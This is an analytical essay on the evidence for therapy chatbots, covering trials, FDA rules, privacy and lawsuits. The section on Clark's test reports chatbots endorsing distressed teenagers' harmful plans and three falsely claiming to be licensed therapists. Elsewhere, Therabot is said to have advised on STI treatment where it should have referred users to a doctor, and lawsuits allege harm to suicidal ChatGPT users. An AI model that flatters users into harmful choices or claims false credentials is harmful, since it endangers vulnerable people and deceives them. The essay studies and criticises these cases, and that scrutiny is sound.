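In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (2017), Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile reported what they believed was the first randomised trial of a text-based therapy chatbot. They recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a US university community. Of these, 34 could chat with the chatbot, Woebot, for two weeks, while the other 36 got a link to a free NIMH ebook about depression in college students. Afterwards, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, against 13.7 for the ebook group, an effect size of 0.44. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety.

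This appears to be the study Oberhaus described to TWiT without naming it. He said a chatbot company's website made very large claims, but the research behind them showed only that the chatbot beat a "government pamphlet" among about 50 students over two weeks. His description is fair, though his number is low. The trial began with 70 people, and 58 provided data at the end.

The trial has more serious problems than its size. The dropout rate was 31% in the ebook group and 9% in the Woebot group. This could bias the result in Woebot's favor if the ebook readers who left had improved, or against it if they had got worse. The researchers couldn't check how many people had read the ebook. The ebook also taught no CBT, so Woebot's advantage might come entirely from its CBT exercises rather than the conversation. Darcy's company made the chatbot, although Stanford collected the data on symptoms.

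Oberhaus told TWiT he was willing to believe that the chatbot was better than a pamphlet. If so, it was also better than nothing, at least for two weeks, unless the pamphlet made students worse. The pamphlet was an ebook, and depression scores hardly changed in the group that received it.

### The 2025 Therabot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues, describes how Therabot's developers compared it with a waiting list. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, with a daily prompt to use it for four weeks, and could keep using it for another four. The others waited eight weeks for access and could seek treatment elsewhere in the meantime.

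Campbell gives Therabot's effect sizes as 0.85 for depression, 0.79 for anxiety and 0.63 for eating problems after four weeks, and 0.90, 0.84 and 0.82 after eight. These are large effects. People also used Therabot for about six hours on average, far more than most digital treatments, and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a human therapist.

But Therabot achieved this under close human supervision. For the first half of the trial, Jacobson read nearly every message, usually within an hour. His team contacted users in crisis, as well as people whom Therabot had advised on treating sexually transmitted infections when it should have told them to see a doctor. A listener to Maximum Fun's *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health* asked what problem the chatbot solves if it needs clinicians to oversee it. Jacobson answered that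 software could eventually flag the few messages that a human needs to see. That might work, but nobody has shown that Therabot helps as much, or is as safe, with so little supervision.

Campbell takes the eight-week results as a sign that the benefit lasted after treatment ended. That can't be right for everyone, because participants could still use Therabot during the last four weeks.

### Reviews of many trials

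The average chatbot does much worse than Therabot. Campbell, a medical student who used ChatGPT to help summarise the research, describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 18 randomised trials with about 3,500 participants. Compared with control groups, chatbots that used CBT had an effect size of 0.25 to 0.33 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Three months later, neither effect was statistically significant. A 2024 meta-analysis by Linardon and colleagues of 176 trials of mental-health apps found a larger effect on depression, 0.53, for the small share of apps that included a chatbot. A November 2025 review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found consistent short-term improvement in depression and mixed results for anxiety.

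Trials also lose many participants. Campbell cites an average dropout rate of about 21%, rising to 26.5% in studies longer than eight weeks. Ordinary users probably give up sooner, since they aren't paid to fill in questionnaires as participants in the Woebot study were.

Oberhaus was wrong when he said in June 2025 that no data showed a chatbot to be better than nothing. The Therabot results had come out in March, and there were already at least 18 trials of CBT chatbots. He may have meant the whole field, because he immediately went on to discuss suicide monitoring in schools. He would have been right to say that nobody had shown a lasting benefit, or any benefit from most of the products on sale.

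Some experts still think the evidence is poor. Charlotte Blease, a professor at Uppsala University who specializes in trial design for digital health products, told KFF Health News in 2026 that "we don't have any good evidence it works". She blames the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for not telling companies how to test their chatbots. Short trials run by developers provide some evidence, but it is weak for a treatment that millions of people might use.

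### Can a chatbot match a therapist?

The Therabot trial had no group that saw a human clinician, so it can't show that bots deliver therapy as well as clinicians or better, which is how MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) introduced it. Jacobson argues that Therabot's effects are about as large as those in trials of CBT with expert therapists. But those trials had different patients and often different comparison groups, and any treatment looks stronger against a waiting list than against a leaflet. He told Maximum Fun that he has no direct evidence comparing Therabot with face-to-face care, though he thinks it is probably already as effective. He wants to test it against therapists next.

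Woebot has come closer to a direct test. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review from November 2025, describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of Woebot were "noninferior" to a CBT group led by a clinician. This normally means that Woebot was not worse by more than a margin the researchers chose beforehand. But the review could give no effect size and found no report of significance testing, so the trial is weak support. Even a firm result would compare Woebot with group therapy, not individual therapy.

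Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports a more striking result from Limbic, a company that sells AI for mental health. Limbic ran the study itself and held every session by text, so the result settles little without an independent trial. Oberhaus's June 2025 position on this half of the question is still very nearly right.

### Do the results apply to ChatGPT?

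Far more people use ChatGPT for support than ever used Therabot, and Jacobson's account of building Therabot gives good reason not to assume the two work alike. His team first trained a model on conversations from online support forums. When they told it they were depressed, it replied that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The next model, trained on transcripts of training videos for therapists, said "mm-hmm" and soon traced people's problems to their mothers, and only about one in ten of its replies was acceptable.

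The team then wrote its own training data. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours writing imaginary conversations based on treatment manuals, and a second person checked each one. After training on these conversations, the chatbot gave good enough replies about nine times in ten, and the team spent two more years on safety. Jacobson says many commercial apps simply instruct a general-purpose model to act as a therapist. He told Pushkin that their makers have no evidence that this works, and he suspects that many of the apps are dangerous.

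His warning doesn't prove that ChatGPT is less helpful than a purpose-built chatbot, and he has an interest in people believing that it is. General models have also improved a great deal since his team began in 2019. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigning 185 adults to a chatbot built for therapy, to ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in assessments. The purpose-built chatbot had somewhat better average results for depression and anxiety, but the differences between the groups weren't significant. With only about 60 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is as good as a purpose-built chatbot, or that either is useless.

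Anyone can use ChatGPT, but a chatbot that does well in a trial may not be available to the public. Jacobson told Maximum Fun that releasing Therabot before a larger trial would not be judicious, and Woebot's app has since closed.

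## Business incentives, privacy and harm to users

Oberhaus complains that companies can sell a chatbot as a wellness product, advertise large effects and publish very little, without having to run a trial that might go badly. He doesn't accuse developers of bad intentions. He told SecureTalk that everyone working on these tools has the interests of suffering people in mind, and he told TWiT that he has "no beef" with Woebot, his usual example.

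### The wellness label

In US law, whether an app counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Mattioli explains in *Pooling Mental Health Data with Chatbots* that the 21st Century Cures Act exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against many apps that help people manage a condition without suggesting a specific treatment. Drayson notes that regulators went further during the pandemic and let companies release digital health apps without clinical trials.

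The same chatbot could be a wellness product if its advertisement offers help with stress, and a medical device if it offers to treat major depression. Companies have a reason to keep their claims vague because, as an expert at Woebot told Mattioli, the FDA might be more motivated to regulate products that make clear claims about a particular condition.

Oberhaus says Woebot worked as a CBT therapist but its website never called it one, which he considers "very intentional". Many newer apps are less careful. KFF Health News found one called OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, whose privacy policy states that it doesn't provide treatment and can't replace professional care. Its founder explained that "people are looking for therapy". Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association pointed out that the word has no legal protection, so anybody can claim to offer it. Oberhaus's account fits Woebot,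 but apps like OhSofia! use the word to attract customers and then deny providing therapy in the small print, which seems worse.

### What silence shows

Oberhaus told TWiT that in his experience, tech companies with data showing their product works "want to tell you about that". He finds it curious that so few mental-health companies do. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but weak evidence that their products don't work.

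A company that publishes no trial results for its app may never have run a trial. Suppose that, of 100 app makers, 80 have never run one, 10 got good results and announced them, and 10 got bad results and kept quiet. Only 10 of the 90 silent companies would be hiding a failure. Silence would therefore be strong evidence that a company had nothing impressive to report, but weak evidence that its product had failed a test. Oberhaus himself said he didn't know whether the data was disappointing or didn't exist yet.

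The published evidence on Woebot isn't limited to the 2017 trial. In *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues reported a randomised trial among new mothers that found "modest preliminary efficacy" against depressive symptoms, a result that would probably be of little use in advertising.

### Woebot's attempt to get FDA clearance

Woebot Health tried to move from wellness to medicine with WB001, an eight-week programme for postpartum depression that combined the chatbot with CBT lessons. Hackett's *Digital chatbot Woebot lands FDA breakthrough designation to tackle postpartum depression* reports that the company designed WB001 as a prescription treatment. In 2021 it received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which offers a company faster and closer dealings with the agency but isn't an approval.

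The company was already running one trial of WB001 when the designation came, and finished it that August, according to the registry entry for Woebot Health's *Postpartum Depression Pivotal Test* (2020). It began another in November 2022. Woebot Health's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic* describes a design close to what Oberhaus asks for. Women with mild to moderate postpartum depression would use either WB001 or an educational app for eight weeks, on top of their usual care, and neither they nor the people assessing them would know which app they had. Woebot Health stopped the trial in May 2023, after enrolling seven women across eight sites, and gave "Internal company decision" as the only reason.

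Two years later, Oberhaus told TWiT that Woebot was "currently doing a FDA trial" of the same thing he could download from Google Play. He seems to have been wrong on both counts, because the registered trial had ended long before and WB001 was a separate prescription programme. According to Woebot Labs in the App Store, even the ordinary app came to require an access code from a healthcare provider, employer or other partner.

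His broader objection holds despite these errors. Woebot Health did offer one version of its chatbot to the public without FDA review while it sought clearance for another. The company was open about this, and its *Payer Woebot for Adolescents Informational Booklet* (2024) told health insurers that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the app, and that it didn't replace clinical care. But these disclaimers didn't change what a depressed user got from the conversation.

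Woebot Health announced in April 2025 that it would retire its app on 30 June. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and said the agency had given no guidance on how to test products built on LLMs. Money can't have been the only obstacle from the start, since the company raised $90 million in 2021 and another $9.5 million a year later, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

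Developers can fairly take this as evidence that regulation puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Woebot closed even though people had written and checked its replies, while anyone could still use ChatGPT for therapy, which the FDA hadn't reviewed it for. But Darcy's account doesn't show that Woebot would have passed FDA review. A company has more reason to fund an expensive trial if it expects a strong result, and Woebot's published results were modest.

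Darcy then kept a team of nine to build something new, and they planned to avoid the FDA this time. That decision fits Oberhaus's argument about incentives rather well. The two sides disagree about whether the FDA asks too much, but both describe a system in which a company does better by claiming less.

### What HIPAA covers

Oberhaus told SecureTalk that many chatbots escape HIPAA, the US health privacy law, because their makers don't market them as medical devices. This confuses HIPAA with FDA rules, which depend on what a product is for. HIPAA depends on who holds the data. It covers healthcare providers, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their records, and contractors who handle patient data for them. When people download a chatbot themselves, the company that receives their data is usually not covered. If a hospital supplies the same chatbot to its patients, HIPAA generally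 applies, even if the chatbot is marketed as a wellness product.

Anyone could use Woebot in its early years. Later, it reached many people through health systems such as Virtua Health in New Jersey, whose doctors offered it to patients waiting for an appointment.

In an undated statement, Darcy wrote that Woebot Health treated all user data as protected health information "even when the data is not legally classified as such", and that it would never sell or share data for advertising. According to the company's *Technically advanced. Responsible AI*, an outside party checked its compliance every year. Mozilla, which reviews the privacy of consumer products, quoted the company's promise but still had "a few concerns" about the privacy policy.

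Oberhaus makes light of companies' voluntary promises to follow HIPAA, saying they do so "because we're nice". The promises carry somewhat more weight than that, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish a company for deceiving its customers. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Still, a company can change its promise or shut down. When Woebot's app shut down, the company pledged to anonymise everyone's account data after 31 July 2025. Oberhaus warns that anonymised data is often easier to trace to a person than people think.

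KFF Health News found several other apps that the App Store listed as not sharing data with advertisers, although their privacy policies said they did. Two companies said they had written the policies in error and would fix them. The founder of one, Tim Rubin of Wellness AI, said an investor had advised him not to rule out advertising, because the data is "the most valuable thing about having an app like this". This reporting is better evidence for Oberhaus's view of the incentives than anything he offers in the two interviews.

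### Crisis Text Line

Oberhaus's main example of misused data involves Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with trained volunteers by text message. Its software estimates how urgent each message is, so that someone about to attempt suicide doesn't wait behind someone who has argued with their parents. Oberhaus calls this very effective, which is probably his most favourable comment on any AI system in the field.

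Crisis Text Line's founder and former chief executive also founded Loris, a company that develops customer-service software. The charity held a stake in Loris and gave it data from crisis conversations, which Loris used to build its product. SecureTalk's host called this a privacy breach, though the charity shared the data deliberately and was not hacked.

Politico revealed the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service, which texters accepted, disclosed the data sharing. Within days, it ended the arrangement in response to criticism and asked Loris to delete the data.

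Oberhaus says nobody who contacted Crisis Text Line had agreed to have their data shared or even knew about it. They had formally agreed through a link to a long legal document, but that is a poor way to get consent from someone who is thinking about suicide, so he is right about what matters. His claim that a psychiatrist who did the same would be in jail, or would at least lose their licence, is weaker. HIPAA lets providers share health data without permission if they have properly removed the details that identify the patient, so the comparison depends on how well Crisis Text Line removed those details.

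Woebot's best-known pledge wouldn't have prevented a deal like this, because training customer-service software isn't advertising. But Darcy also stated that research, health and employer partners received data only if users had explicitly agreed. That commitment would have helped Crisis Text Line's users, and it is worth looking for in any app's policy.

### How chatbots answer people in trouble

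In these interviews, Oberhaus says much more about unproven benefits and surveillance than about chatbots giving dangerous replies, and most of the evidence on harmful replies comes from other people. He did mention a young man who took his own life after using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personas. But another guest on TWiT, the journalist Jacob Ward, brought up the research on chatbots flattering their users.

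In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested 10 chatbots by posing as three troubled teenagers: a 15-year-old girl with depression who had stopped seeing anyone, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode, and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. Each teenager asked the chatbot to support two bad ideas. Clark praised the chatbots for being helpful, pressed them for a clear answer, and counted only explicit support.

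| What the teenager proposed | Chatbots that supported it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Staying in her room for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Dropping out of school | 4 |
| Joining her AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| Dating a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Taking a knife to school | 1 |
| Trying cocaine | 0 |

Clark gives the total as 19 out of 60, or 32%, although these figures add up to 20. All the chatbots responded at once to explicit talk of suicide, but three missed it when the girl called it crossing over to eternity. A therapist would be expected to catch this, because people often hint at suicide before they mention it directly. Only a few chatbots suggested that stopping psychiatric medication in secret might be a problem.

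The 32% figure is an unreliable estimate of how often chatbots give bad advice. Nearly half of the endorsements were of a single proposal, to spend a month in the bedroom, and without it the rate falls to 22%. Clark chose the chatbots and the scenarios himself, and no human therapists took the same test. The models behind these products have also changed a lot since 2025.

The results give little evidence that chatbots built for mental health are safer. ChatGPT and Gemini each supported one of the six proposals. Of the four products marketed as therapeutic support, three also supported one, and the fourth, Earkick's Panda, supported three. The two companion chatbots did worst overall, with Nomi supporting five proposals and Replika three. Three of the 10 chatbots told the supposed teenager that they were licensed therapists.

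At least one developer has reached a harsher conclusion than Oberhaus. Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, reports that Joe Braidwood closed his startup, Yara AI, because he decided it was too dangerous.

### The lawsuits

KFF Health News counted at least a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026 that allege wrongful death or serious harm, after ChatGPT users died by suicide or were hospitalized. Most plaintiffs say the person started using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as schoolwork and later began to confide in it. They argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. The cases were on their way to being combined in a class action. Google and Character.AI were settling other wrongful-death suits.

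OpenAI has denied in court that its product caused self-harm. In one case it argued that the user had misused ChatGPT by getting it to talk about suicide. Outside court, its chief executive, Sam Altman, has conceded that people in a fragile state can get worse when using a model like GPT-4o, which the company released in 2024. OpenAI says it works with mental-health experts and refers users to the US suicide hotline. It has published data suggesting that its models are handling these conversations better, but some outside research suggests the problems are growing.

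These are allegations, and lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, because people don't sue over conversations that helped. Someone who was already suicidal might also have died without using a chatbot. But the lawsuits concern the people for whom a bad reply matters most, and clinical trials often exclude those people. Woebot's postpartum trial, for instance, excluded women who had ever attempted suicide.

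### His remedies and the law

According to Drayson, the remedies in Oberhaus's book include clinical trials, explainable algorithms, open data, public registries of AI systems, and laws that make somebody accountable. Oberhaus told SecureTalk that an algorithm shouldn't be deployed unless it meets the standards we set for a psychiatrist, who has legal duties to the patient.

The FDA's advisers want much the same as Oberhaus for products that claim to treat depression. In November 2025 they considered a hypothetical LLM therapist, available on prescription to adults with major depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that they wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, and a label explaining how the makers had shown that the product worked. They doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison group. For versions sold without a prescription,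 they asked for long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators.

The FDA's digital health committee only gives advice, and the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) notes that its meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, which leaves out ChatGPT. Responding to Charlotte Blease's complaint about the lack of testing guidance, the health department told KFF Health News that AI products under the FDA's authority must already give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before sale. That requirement applies to medical devices, so the wellness label is valuable to companies because it can keep their products exempt.

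Nevada, Illinois and California have passed laws against presenting a chatbot as a therapist or a licensed professional. Such a rule alone does little to address Oberhaus's complaint, since Woebot already avoided the word "therapist". A company can comply by renaming its app without changing the conversations.

An Illinois law from August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and bars therapists from letting software make treatment decisions. Nevada also restricts AI systems built to provide mental-health care. These rules are stricter than anything Oberhaus proposes for chatbots, because a product could pass every trial he asks for and still be illegal. But they mainly target products offered as therapy, so they do little for people who confide in a general chatbot.

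California's law on companion chatbots, passed in October 2025, comes closer to his idea of accountability. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. None of the three states requires a company to show that its chatbot helps users.

App developers, policymakers and campaigners told the Associated Press that this patchwork neither protects users nor holds the makers of harmful products accountable (Fortune, 2025). Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs Earkick, said millions of people use these tools and "they're not going back". If she is right, banning products sold as therapy may lead more people to use products that are not sold that way.

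Oberhaus told SecureTalk that it was unclear who is responsible when an algorithm's advice leads to serious harm. Courts could begin to clarify this if the cases against OpenAI reach a judgment. The Character.AI settlements leave the question open because they avoid a ruling on whether the company was at fault.
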